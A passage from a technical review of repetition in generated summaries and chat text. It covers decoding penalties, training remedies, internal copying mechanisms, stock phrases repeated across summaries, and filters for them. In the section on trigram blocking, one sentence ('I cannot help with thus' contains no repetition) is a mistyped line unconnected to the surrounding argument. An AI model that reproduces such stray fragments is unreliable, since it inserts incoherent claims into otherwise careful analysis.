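Breakers also limit the penalty on loops of short lines, because each breaker resets the match. If the longest stretch without a breaker has six tokens, at most five can match before the sixth, so the penalty never exceeds 0.8 × 1.75³ ≈ 4.3, however often the loop repeats.

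Chen and Wang counted a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens. In four sets of tests, with 1,780 texts per setting, DRY reduced loops from 233 to 109. Across all six models they tested this way, 199 loops remained with DRY on, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without a breaker. Most loops arose in structured output such as tables and data records. DRY removed every loop in ordinary prose. It should therefore protect a summary in paragraphs fairly well, but one made of short bullet points or quotations less well.

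One remedy adds a second penalty to DRY that grows with the number of times the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens. It ignores breakers, the tokens that interrupt DRY's matching of repeated sequences. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, it reduced the number of loops from 167 with DRY alone to 34, and the number that ran to the length limit from 150 to zero.

### What blocking hides from a filter

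If the decoder can't repeat a trigram, seq-rep-n is zero for every n from 3 upwards, so the usual repetition detector passes every summary, even bad ones. The model may still keep returning to the same fact, but it has to reword it or produce worse text.

Some results for chat models fit this. Chen and Wang found fewer loops with long breaker-free stretches when DRY was on, but loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83. They suggest that text steered out of one loop can fall into another. The phrase "I cannot help with thus" contains no repetition.

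For summaries, the readability scores from Liu and colleagues are the closest available measurement. With the trigram rule, the plain network repeated about as much as human writers, with 31.91% repeated words against 33.79% in human summaries and 3.17% repeated pairs against 2.98%. Yet its readability score was only 3.62, so poor summaries remained after the rule had removed the excess repetition. The judges gave each summary one overall score, so the study doesn't show how often the rule turned a repeated sentence into a paraphrase, a false statement or garble.

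Badly broken text can pass the trigram rule if it repeats no trigram. Paulus and colleagues trained one model purely to maximise ROUGE, and one of its summaries ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." even though the rule was on. They attribute these fragments to the training, which gave the model their highest ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail, 41.16, but their lowest readability score, 4.18 out of 10.

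A system meant to withhold repetitive summaries should therefore check for repetition before suppressing it. It could generate a first draft without blocking and check that, which would mean generating some summaries twice. Or it could count how often the rule blocked the decoder's first choice, since each block detects a repetition that would otherwise go unrecorded. This count would need a threshold because it would include harmless repetitions, such as recurring names.

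### Repairing the finished summary

Repairing a summary after generation leaves the first draft available for checking. In *Summary Refinement through Denoising*, Nikolov, Calmanovici and Hahnloser (2019) trained a second network to clean up summaries. They took human summaries from CNN/DailyMail, copied a random sentence to the end of about 85% of them, and trained the network to restore the originals. They compared the network with a simple program that deletes any sentence whose words overlap by more than 80% with another sentence.

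The repeat rate is the average share of a sentence's words that also occur in the rest of the summary. It is high even for human writing because common words recur.

| Summaries | Repeat rate | ROUGE-1 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 28.86 | – | 61.21 |
| Basic recurrent network | 51.90 | 35.61 | 58.46 |
| Repaired by the second network | 27.65 | 36.50 | 48.34 |
| Repaired by deleting sentences | 26.84 | 36.41 | 47.31 |

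Both methods roughly halved the repeat rate, and the trained network did no better overall than the deletion rule. Both also shortened the summaries by about a sixth or more, because they deleted duplicates without replacing them. In one summary, three of the four sentences said that the footballer Dani Alves had been unable to agree a new deal. The network deleted two of them, leaving a two-sentence summary without repetition, but ROUGE-1 fell from 34 to 28.

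Nikolov and colleagues also repaired the output of the 2018 system that chooses between combinations of sentences. The repeat rate fell only from 39.29 to 38.78 with the second network and to 37.71 with deletion, and ROUGE-1 dropped very slightly. The system still repeated far more sentences than human writers do. Its summary of the Alves story states the failed deal in two differently worded sentences, one about "alves" and the other about "the 31-year-old". The second network removed the first sentence and shortened the other, but the deletion rule can catch such a pair only if the two sentences share enough words.

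## Why one repeated sentence leads to more

Coverage is based on the idea that a summariser repeats a sentence because its attention returns to the same passage of the article. Language models also repeat themselves when they have no article to summarise, so at least part of the cause must lie elsewhere. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for this other cause in the text the model has already written.

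People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer with 750 million parameters on the collection and had it continue articles by greedy decoding. On average, 14.5% of the sentences in a continuation were duplicates. In one continuation, about a lunar crater, the model wrote over and over that the crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands.

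### What each copy does to the next

For the sentence "I love oranges", for example, the researchers gave the model the words "I love" and noted the probability of "oranges". They then put a full copy of the sentence before these words and noted the probability again, repeating this with up to 100 copies. They did this for every token of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

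A single copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. As copies accumulated, the average probability and the share of tokens that greedy decoding would choose both rose, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. They plot the curves but don't give the values.

Even the strings of random words became more probable with each repetition. The model can't have predicted them from their meaning, so it must have been copying. But the probability of ordinary sentences started higher, rose faster and reached a higher maximum. Greedy decoding and beam search favour probable text, so the sentences they produce should be especially prone to repetition.

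The experiment better explains why a loop continues than why it starts, because the researchers supplied the copies themselves. The averages also combine the first word of a sentence, where the model could still begin a different one, with later words, where it has already started repeating the sentence. The model had no source document, and having one might weaken the effect in a summariser.

### DITTO: training against the rise

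Xu and colleagues' remedy, DITTO, trains the model on the same kind of artificial text. It repeats a sentence from the training data until the text reaches the maximum length, and gives each token in the nth copy the loss

loss = −log(1 − |p_n − λ × p_(n−1)|),

where p_n is the token's probability in that copy and p_(n−1) its probability in the copy before. With λ = 0.9, a token that had a probability of 0.6 in one copy should have 0.54 in the next. If the model gives it 0.8 instead, the loss is −log 0.74 = 0.30. After ten more copies the target is down to 0.21. Half the training uses this loss and half is ordinary training, so that the model can still repeat a name when it needs to.

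After DITTO training, the probabilities fell quickly as copies accumulated, but they still rose after unlikelihood training, an older method that penalises the model for giving probability to words it has already used. The table shows the results for greedy continuations of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how improbable real text is under the model, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
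|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.30% | 7.40% | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and whole sequences | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | – |

DITTO halved the repeated 4-grams but left them at 20 times the human rate. The stronger form of unlikelihood training removed far more repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that its continuations usually had little to do with the opening text. Judges preferred DITTO's continuations in 65% of comparisons between the two. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) reported a much smaller benefit from DITTO on the same collection, where repeated 4-grams fell only from 32.64% to 28.34%.

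Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BART for summarisation with DITTO, repeating a sentence from the human summary and leaving the article unchanged. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.11 to 44.41, ROUGE-2 from 21.21 to 21.45 and ROUGE-L from 40.83 to 41.16. These gains are small, but larger than the variation between training runs, which was 0.03 or less.

These results don't show that DITTO reduced repetition, though. Both versions of BART also used the trigram rule, which already prevents most exact repetition, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often the summaries restated a fact. DITTO may have helped by steering BART away from sentences that the rule would have interrupted, but the experiment doesn't test this.

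### Unlikelihood training in a summariser

Nair and Singh did measure repetition in summaries, with a much weaker model. They adapted the unlikelihood loss that Welleck and colleagues had devised for language models. For each word y_i of the human summary, the loss is

−log p(y_i) − γ × Σ log(1 − p(c)),

where the sum runs over every different word c that appeared earlier in the summary, except y_i itself, and γ is 1. Take the last word of "The mayor resigned today". If "today" has a probability of 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.69. If the model also gives 0.05 to "the", 0.3 to "mayor" and 0.1 to "resigned", these add 0.51, for a total of 1.21.

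On CNN/DailyMail, average seq-rep-4 fell from 0.242 to 0.094 and ROUGE-1 rose from 21.25 to 25.39. Nair and Singh also tried a coverage penalty, which grows when the model keeps assigning probability to the same output word, but it lowered seq-rep-4 only to 0.221.

After unlikelihood training, the court summary no longer loops on "the middle of". But it now gives the defendant "a three-month suspended jail term", which is two years in the article, followed by "a two-year community community service". A filter based on repeated 4-grams would probably not flag this summary.

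The large gain in ROUGE probably reflects how poor the original model was. Xu and colleagues applied token-level unlikelihood training to BART and got a ROUGE-1 score of 44.17, compared with 44.11 without it.

### Where the tendency comes from

Welleck and colleagues attribute repetition to the training objective, which rewards only predicting the next token. The success of unlikelihood training supports this explanation, but Li and colleagues reduced repetition without changing the objective. Their "repetition dropout" prevents the model from attending to some of the repeated phrases in its training text, so it can't rely on them to predict the next word. This reduced repeated 4-grams from 32.64% to 2.14%, while hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced them only to 22.66%.

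Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to repeat from repetition in their training data. They sorted the text within each of five collections by how repetitive it was, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

The repetition in the training data was mostly good writing. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikitext-103 and found that nearly half were grammatical and about a quarter concerned the article's topic. Hiding the earlier mention clearly changed the model's predictions only for the topic words. Copying is therefore useful, and repetition dropout worsens perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. The harm could be greater for a summariser, which has to carry names over from the document.

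They also argue, on weaker evidence, that rival remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training data. ScaleGrad, a relative of unlikelihood training, cut repeated word pairs from 47.05% to 12.49% when it penalised all earlier words. Penalising only the repeated words gave 17.53%, and penalising an equal number of random words gave 22.97%. Penalising repeated words therefore helped more, but penalising random words still achieved about 70% of the full reduction.

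Nucleus sampling largely suppresses the tendency, as it did in the GPT-2 tests by Holtzman and colleagues. In the ordinary model of Xu and colleagues, it cut repeated sentences from 14.5% to 0.008%. Sampling is not always this effective. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model fell into loops in 5.9% of texts with nucleus sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding. After they removed parts of the network and fine-tuned what remained, the rates rose to at least 12.4% and 63.1% respectively.

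Lee and colleagues then went back to the point where each loop began, replaced two tokens with other likely ones, and let the original model continue. Loops fell to 0.7% with sampling and 10.8% with greedy decoding. This requires hindsight, since a system can't detect a loop until something has recurred, but it suggests that many loops depend on a choice between words that are almost equally likely.

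A model has some risk of entering a loop and, once in it, some chance of staying there at each step. The chance of staying matters more for long loops because it compounds. If that chance is 0.99, a loop has a 0.37 probability of lasting another 100 steps, compared with 0.006 if it is 0.95.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They start with a simplified model that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. Under greedy decoding every word then has a fixed successor, so the text must loop as soon as any word recurs. For decoding in general, they define an average repetition probability

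R = Σ tr(B^(2k)) ÷ m^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, and tr(B^(2k)) is the sum of the probabilities of returning to the same word after 2k steps. m is the average number of words that can follow a given word. With greedy decoding, m is 1 and R can grow without limit.

Fu and colleagues derive from this that the risk grows with a word's "inflow", the sum of its probabilities after every other word. If many words lead to the same word, the text easily returns to it. To reduce this risk, they merge high-inflow words with the words before them into single tokens, and report much less repetition in translation and language modelling. In tests by Li and colleagues, this method lowered repeated word pairs only from 47.05% to 41.91%, and most of this benefit remained when they merged only the pairs repeated within a sentence.

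Xu and colleagues object that real models take account of much more than the last word. In the simplified model, the probability of "oranges" after "love" is the same however often the sentence has occurred, so self-reinforcement can't happen. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real models by assuming that these differ from the simplified one in small, random ways, but self-reinforcement consistently raises the probability.

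A comparison of 17 models also gives inflow little support. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started each model from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most likely next token given only the last two. Some runs ended on a token that repeated forever. The most common of these tokens had more inflow than typical words of similar frequency in only one of the 13 models where the two could be compared.

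Training data didn't determine the rate of repetition either. Two models of similar size, trained on the same text collection, got stuck repeating one token in 43.2% and 5.2% of runs. These results come from two-token contexts, and as few as nine tokens of preceding text can change them greatly, so they are weak evidence of how a summariser behaves when given a whole article.

The explanations are largely compatible. Human text repeats its topic words, models trained to predict the next word learn to copy them, and decoding that always picks the most likely word can turn this copying into a loop. The evidence is strongest for data and decoding, because repetition fell when researchers changed either one directly.

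### Copying inside the network

A Transformer layer runs several attention calculations, or heads, in parallel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how some of them, called induction heads, copy earlier text. Given the tokens A B C A B, a head in an earlier layer has already marked C as the token that followed B. At the second B, the induction head uses that mark to attend to C and makes C more likely to come next. This is useful for names and quotations, but it would also continue a loop of repeated sentences.

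Copying also involves individual neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) compared activity before and after repetition began in 1,000 looping texts from each of four models. A small number of neurons became more active as the loops continued. Switching them off removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, which leaves most of the problem unexplained. In two of the three models they compared, the layers with the most repetition neurons did not closely match the layers containing induction heads.

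More recently, researchers have looked for "features", patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the network and that are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, found repetition features in the middle and final layers of three models. Strengthening these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, also found traces in early layers. Suppressing them cut loop rates by 57% on average, though the tests mainly used models that also process images, with inputs designed to cause loops.

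*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that repetition features in Qwen models rose sharply when an endless loop began and stayed high, but stayed near zero in a normal response. The features were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. A detector based on them could therefore flag a summariser for correctly copying a long name or a quotation.

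### Identical loops with different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, produced the same loops in two ways. First, they gave Pythia, a family of open language models, the beginnings of 16,000 human-written sentences and used greedy decoding. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 82% of the continuations became repetitive. Second, they showed the model each repeated passage twice, without the original opening, and it produced the same loop.

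After the human-written openings, the model's confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little to the loop. When the model saw only the repeated passage, its confidence began low and rose sharply at about the second repetition. In that case, a few heads contributed most of the effect, and some made repetition less likely. Two heads were active in both cases, but after a human-written opening they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the passage. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can therefore begin through one mechanism and continue by copying.

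Sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When several copies were already in the text, loops without an opening kept the same wording, while those with a human-written opening often switched to repeating a different passage. The contrast was weaker in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. If summarisers behave similarly, no single internal signal or remedy is likely to work for every loop.

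### Why low confidence is the wrong alarm

In both kinds of loop, the model became very confident after a few repetitions. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one proposed explanation, in which induction heads come to dominate the output and alternatives to the copied token lose nearly all their probability.

This makes low confidence a poor way to detect loops. Suppose a model writes a sentence, giving each word a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2. If it then repeats the sentence nine times and gives each word a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole summary falls to about 1.12. A filter that withheld summaries with high perplexity would be more likely to pass the loop than the single sentence. Low confidence might still give some warning before a loop begins, since the model had low confidence at the start of some of the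 loops Mahaut and Franzon studied.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats high confidence as the warning sign. Its monitor counts consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds a threshold, and combines this count with measures of word variety and compressibility. It intervenes only if the text has also stopped adding anything new or its ending keeps recurring. This extra condition is sensible because a model may be just as confident when copying a quotation as when stuck in a loop.

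## Stock phrases repeated across summaries of different documents

Coverage, the trigram rule and DRY each work on one text at a time, so they don't stop a summariser from using the same sentence in summaries of different documents. Salkar and colleagues looked for phrases repeated across summaries generated by BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

They fine-tuned each model on five collections: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit posts, scientific papers, and medical reviews that summarise randomised controlled trials. They tested every trained model on all five collections, which makes 75 combinations of model, training data and test data. With the human summaries of the same documents, they had 731,406 summaries.

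### Two scores

Both of their scores use n-grams of at least four words that occur in two or more summaries from the same source. The dataset score is the share of summaries that contain at least one such n-gram.

The score for a single summary is

R = log(ΣN_k + 1),

where N_k is the number of summaries that contain the kth repeated n-gram. If a summary contains one phrase found in 73 summaries and another found in 5, R is log(73 + 5 + 1) = log 79, or 4.37 with natural logarithms. A summary that shares nothing scores log 1 = 0.

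The table gives the dataset scores for human summaries and for models tested on the kind of text they were trained on.

| Collection | Test summaries | Human | BART | T5 | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 11,490 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| XSum | 11,334 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Reddit | 16,000 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Scientific papers | 6,440 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
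| Medical trials | 466 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

All three models repeat phrases across news summaries more often than journalists do. On Reddit they do so about as often as people, probably because Reddit summaries mostly copy the post, and different posts have different wording. Only 3% of the 4-grams in the human Reddit summaries are absent from the post, compared with 94% in XSum.

The rows are harder to compare with one another because a larger collection gives each summary more chances of a match, and dividing by the number of summaries doesn't correct for that. The medical reviews must be very formulaic to reach 0.88 with only 466 summaries.

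### Adverts, letters from Africa and insufficient evidence

A PEGASUS model trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail generated the phrase "Click here for all the latest transfer news", which appears nowhere in that training or test data. Salkar and colleagues suggest that such text may come from pre-training.

Other stock phrases don't fit the genre of the document being summarised. A BART model trained on scientific papers put "this paper reports the results of an investigation" into 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a schoolgirl's killer. The exact phrase occurs in only 2 of the 203,037 papers in the training data, although parts of it are more common. A PEGASUS model trained on XSum described a Reddit comment about friendship as one of a "series of letters from African journalists", and the Reddit user GustavoM as a film-maker and columnist.

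The phrase "However, there is insufficient evidence to" appears in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries of scientific papers (17%), including one about lattice simulations in particle physics. It is more harmful than an advert because a reader would take it for one of the paper's findings.

Salkar and colleagues found the examples by hand, looking for phrases that clearly didn't fit the documents. These examples show what can go wrong, but not what share of the repeated phrases are faults.

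### What makes a model repeat itself

BART's high scores might be due only to the length of its summaries. On CNN/DailyMail they averaged 103 words, about twice the human average of 52, and a longer summary has more chances to share a phrase with another summary. Salkar and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much R changes with each factor when the others stay the same. The factors were summary length, model, training data, test data, and the pairing of training with test data.

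BART added 1.79 to R compared with human writers, which multiplies the underlying count by about 6 because R is a logarithm. The researchers then limited BART's summaries to 50 tokens, which brought the CNN/DailyMail average down to 37 words, shorter than the other models' summaries. The coefficient fell only to 1.60, a factor of about 5, so length explains little of the difference. The regression doesn't separate BART's design from its pre-training data, so either could be the cause.

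The regression coefficients for T5 and PEGASUS, −0.11 and −0.02, put both models close to human writers, but in the scores for individual datasets both exceed the human figures on news. The regression estimates a single average effect for each model across all collections, so these coefficients don't mean that T5 and PEGASUS repeat news phrases no more than journalists do.

Salkar and colleagues also conclude that repetition increases under domain shift, when a model summarises documents unlike those it was trained on. They suggest that the model then uses stock phrases more. Their evidence is that including the pairings of training and test data improved the regression, with a p-value far below 0.001. However, with 731,406 summaries, even small effects reach that level, and the test doesn't show whether repetition rises or falls.

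The table below adds up the published coefficients. Each figure is the change in R, for a given model and summary length, relative to training and testing on CNN/DailyMail. The columns are the test collections, and bold marks figures where the training and test data match.

| Trained on | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Reddit | Scientific papers | Medical trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | **0** | −0.37 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.95 |
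| XSum | 0.24 | **−0.02** | 0.16 | 1.45 | 0.10 |
| Reddit | −0.37 | −0.41 | **−1.60** | 0.78 | −0.92 |
| Scientific papers | 1.43 | 1.21 | 1.40 | **2.49** | 0.03 |
| Medical trials | 2.28 | 1.84 | 2.16 | 5.73 | **3.74** |

Only figures in the same column are comparable, because R also depends on the number of summaries in the test set. Repetition was higher than with matching training data in 10 of the 20 mismatched pairings and lower in the other 10, so domain shift doesn't consistently increase repetition.

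The training data seems to matter more than domain shift. Models trained on reviews of medical trials repeated themselves most on every test collection, including their own. Those reviews are formulaic, but the small training set may also encourage stock phrases. It had only 3,721 reviews, while every other collection had at least 67,000 training examples. Domain shift clearly makes the phrases inappropriate, since "insufficient evidence" is often a fair conclusion in a medical review but almost never in a news summary.

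### Could the score filter summaries?

Salkar and colleagues designed their scores to compare systems and didn't test them as detectors. The dataset scores still give a rough estimate of how well a filter would work, if one assumes that the human summaries are sound. A filter that rejected every summary sharing a four-word phrase with another would reject 96% of BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries, but also 69% of the human ones. On scientific papers, it would reject 99% of each.

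A threshold on R would be less crude, but R depends on how many earlier summaries the program has stored. If the store doubles in size and the model repeats phrases at the same rate, the counts roughly double and R rises by about 0.7, although the summary is no worse. A new system has no stored summaries, so it would miss the first few copies of every stock phrase.

It would probably help to compare how often a phrase occurs in the system's summaries with how often people use it in summaries of the same kind, so that standard scientific phrases aren't filtered out. A program could also check whether the phrase occurs in the source document. Absence from the source proves little by itself, since 80% of the 4-grams in human CNN/DailyMail summaries are absent from the article. But a phrase is very suspicious if it recurs across many summaries, is missing from their sources and is rare in human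 writing. "Click here for all the latest transfer news" would probably meet all three criteria. Salkar and colleagues noticed that the repeated phrases often weren't in the source documents, but they didn't build a filter based on this.

### Rote learning from repeated training summaries

Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, studied repetition in the training data. They gave three models trained on XSum a recent article about the congressional investigation of the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The models were BART, PEGASUS and BRIO, which adds another training stage to a model such as BART. All three instead wrote about the investigation into Russian meddling in the 2016 election, which XSum's training summaries mention several times.

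The wording of the error differed between models, so a search for repeated n-grams could easily miss it. A filter would have to detect that the article is about a different investigation.

Choubey and colleagues then grouped test articles by the share of 4-grams in the human summary that also occurred in the training summaries. On XSum, ROUGE-2 was up to five times as high for the group with the most overlap as for the group with the least. On CNN/DailyMail, it was about 1.5 times as high. In the high-overlap XSum group, the models also supplied more names and other details that matched the human summary but weren't in the article, so memorised facts account for part of the average score.

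They propose a simple rule for cleaning the training data:

1. Put the training examples in random order.
2. Go through them one by one, counting how often each 4-gram occurs in the summaries kept so far.
3. Leave out any example that would take a 4-gram over a fixed limit.

The rule keeps about 136,000 of XSum's 204,000 examples with a limit of 25, and 44,000 with a limit of 2. On novel articles, BART models trained on the smallest selections reached up to 95% of the ROUGE-2 score of models trained on all the examples. They also included fewer names that weren't in the article. They did worse on familiar articles, which lowered their average.

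To limit that loss, Choubey and colleagues also tried training on all the data first and applying the rule only to BRIO's extra stage, where a model learns to rank several of its own summaries by ROUGE. With a limit of 25, average ROUGE-2 fell from 25.31 to 24.99 on XSum and rose from 23.73 to 23.79 on CNN/DailyMail.

The comparison used 100 recent CNN articles. The table shows the percentage of articles on which each model did better; the rest were ties.

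| Training | Fewer invented facts: limited data | Fewer invented facts: all data | More key points: limited data | More key points: all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, fine-tuning | 17 | 13 | 34 | 24 |
| CNN/DailyMail, fine-tuning | 7 | 2 | 30 | 29 |
| XSum, with BRIO stage | 19 | 7 | 36 | 13 |
| CNN/DailyMail, with BRIO stage | 9 | 8 | 34 | 28 |

The limit did better in all eight comparisons, but several of the gaps could be due to chance, and three of the paper's authors did the judging. The gains on XSum with the BRIO stage are the most convincing.

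Choubey and colleagues didn't count stock phrases in the output, so there is only indirect evidence that cleaning would remove them. Cleaning the fine-tuning data also wouldn't have caught the PEGASUS model's football advert, because the advert did not occur in that data.

### News summaries by large language models

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* applied a version of R that counts only 4-grams to 500 CNN/DailyMail summaries from each of six language models. The average score was 3.84 for human summaries, 3.91 for GPT-4 and 4.94 for StableLM. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, scored 3.61, lower than the human summaries.

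Much of the difference came from length. When the researchers cut all summaries of an article to the length of the shortest, the human average was 2.76 and the models ranged from 2.76 to 2.88. On this evidence, large language models repeat exact phrases across news summaries only slightly more than journalists do. But this method removes the endings of longer summaries, where lines like "click here" tend to appear. *SPA* (2026), which measures repetition among machine-written rewordings of source articles, also shortens texts, cutting each to 100 words.

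Repeated grammar is much more common than repeated wording. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences, which they call templates. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template, although the only word they have in common is "a".

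One study took 500 documents from each collection and looked for the most common six-word templates. On CNN/DailyMail, 36% of human summaries contained at least one, compared with 83% to 97% of the summaries by nine models. The models' summaries were longer, but they also contained about two to three times as many templates per word. For film reviews, 98% of GPT-4o's summaries contained a template, compared with 46% of human ones, but the rate per word was almost the same. For medical reviews, the human share was 83%, so this measure also works poorly in formulaic genres.

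Changing the decoding method made little difference for one model, OLMo. The share of its film summaries containing a template stayed between 96% and 98% across greedy decoding and nine sampling settings. Sampling greatly reduces loops, but it doesn't seem to remove this kind of repetition. About three quarters of OLMo's templates were among the most common sequences in a sample of its pre-training data, compared with about a third of other sequences from its output. This suggests the model learned the templates before fine-tuning.

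A summary that contains a template may still be accurate, so the template is a poor reason to withhold it. If about 90% of a system's summaries contain templates, filtering them out would leave only about 10%.

### Overused phrases in stories and chat

Most recent work on stock phrases concerns stories and chatbot answers, where people call generic machine-written text "slop". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a list of overused phrases by comparing 2,000 stories from a model with human writing. Ignoring common words such as "against", they found that the trigram "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in the human texts.

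Their sampler checks the text after every token. When a listed phrase appears, it goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token, and draws again:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s),

where s sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and s is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, and the sampler rejects any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. "Tapestry" therefore stays, as it should.

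At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase, and a GPT-5 judge rated the stories slightly higher than before. But the sampler cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96% with 8,000. To avoid this delay, Paech and colleagues also used the sampler's corrections to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma's output and 66% from Llama 3.3 70B's.

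They tested only creative writing, but the list solves two problems with using R as a filter. Once complete, it doesn't require a store of past outputs, and the comparison with human writing keeps it from flagging phrases that are also common there. A summarisation system could build its own list by comparing its past summaries with human ones. It should probably withhold a flagged summary rather than reword it, since rewording a false claim of "insufficient evidence" wouldn't make it true.

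Lists of stock phrases can be quite precise. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) collected the 80 leading candidates for overused four-word openings in English and Spanish stories, and human reviewers confirmed 94% of them as stock phrases. The exceptions were conventions such as "once upon a time". However, that figure counts phrases rather than individual uses, and a stock phrase may still be appropriate in a particular text. In one test, simply telling the model to avoid clichés raised the share of stories with the most common opening from 32.5% to 53.8%.

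Lists of stock phrases also go out of date. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Well-known markers like "delve" and "tapestry" were typically no more common than in human writing, but repeated openings were still widespread. They had each model answer the same task up to ten times and scored how often the answers began with the same five words, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models' scores ranged from 24.8 to 91.2. Answers to the same task should resemble each other more than summaries of different documents do, so these scores would overstate the problem for a summariser.

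Any change in training can give a model new verbal habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality. Answers in that personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained two thirds of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, and training new models on earlier output probably reinforced it.

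OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained words for creatures such as goblins. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone still had to check the list. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI's coding tool needed an instruction not to mention goblins.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose measuring the share of answers that contain a given phrase and the share in which it is also unnecessary or inappropriate. Dividing the second share by the first gives the precision of a filter that flags the phrase. If 17% of all summaries contain "insufficient evidence" and 15% of all summaries use it unnecessarily or inappropriately, the filter's precision is about 88%. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

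Broader judgements of slop are much less reliable. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had three professional copy-editors label news articles and answers to search questions. The editors hardly agreed more often than chance on which texts were slop. The best simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.68, and GPT-5 found only 12% of the texts the editors labelled as slop, with a precision of 38%. A filter for stock phrases is more likely to work if it looks for specific phrases that don't belong in the summary.

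## Runaway repetition in summarisers built on large language models

Large language models mostly write fluent summaries, but some still get stuck repeating the same text. Fine-tuning can make this much more or much less common. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted the runaway summaries from eight versions of a summariser, which allows a direct comparison of training methods.

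The experiments used two collections in which each summary covers several documents. Multi-News has 5,622 test sets of related news articles, with human summaries averaging 263 words. Multi-XScience has 5,093 test sets. For each one, the system reads the abstracts of a scientific paper and of the papers it cites, then writes the paragraph on related work. The human versions average 116 words.

### One small model, trained in different ways

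Li and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters. They tested it without further training, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that also listed each document's topics. They then trained it in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to predict the next token of human summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight summaries of its own per set of documents and received a reward for each. Training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

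The rewards came from a model that predicts human preferences, from ROUGE, or from a comparison of topics. For the topic reward, a language model lists the topics of the documents and of the summary, and the reward is higher when the lists match more closely.

The table shows the share of summaries that ran on and repeated themselves.

| Version | Multi-News | Multi-XScience | ROUGE-1 on Multi-News |
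|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.37% | 0.04% | 27.22 |
| Base model, topics in the prompt | 2.41% | 0.14% | 28.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.92% | 3.14% | 43.24 |
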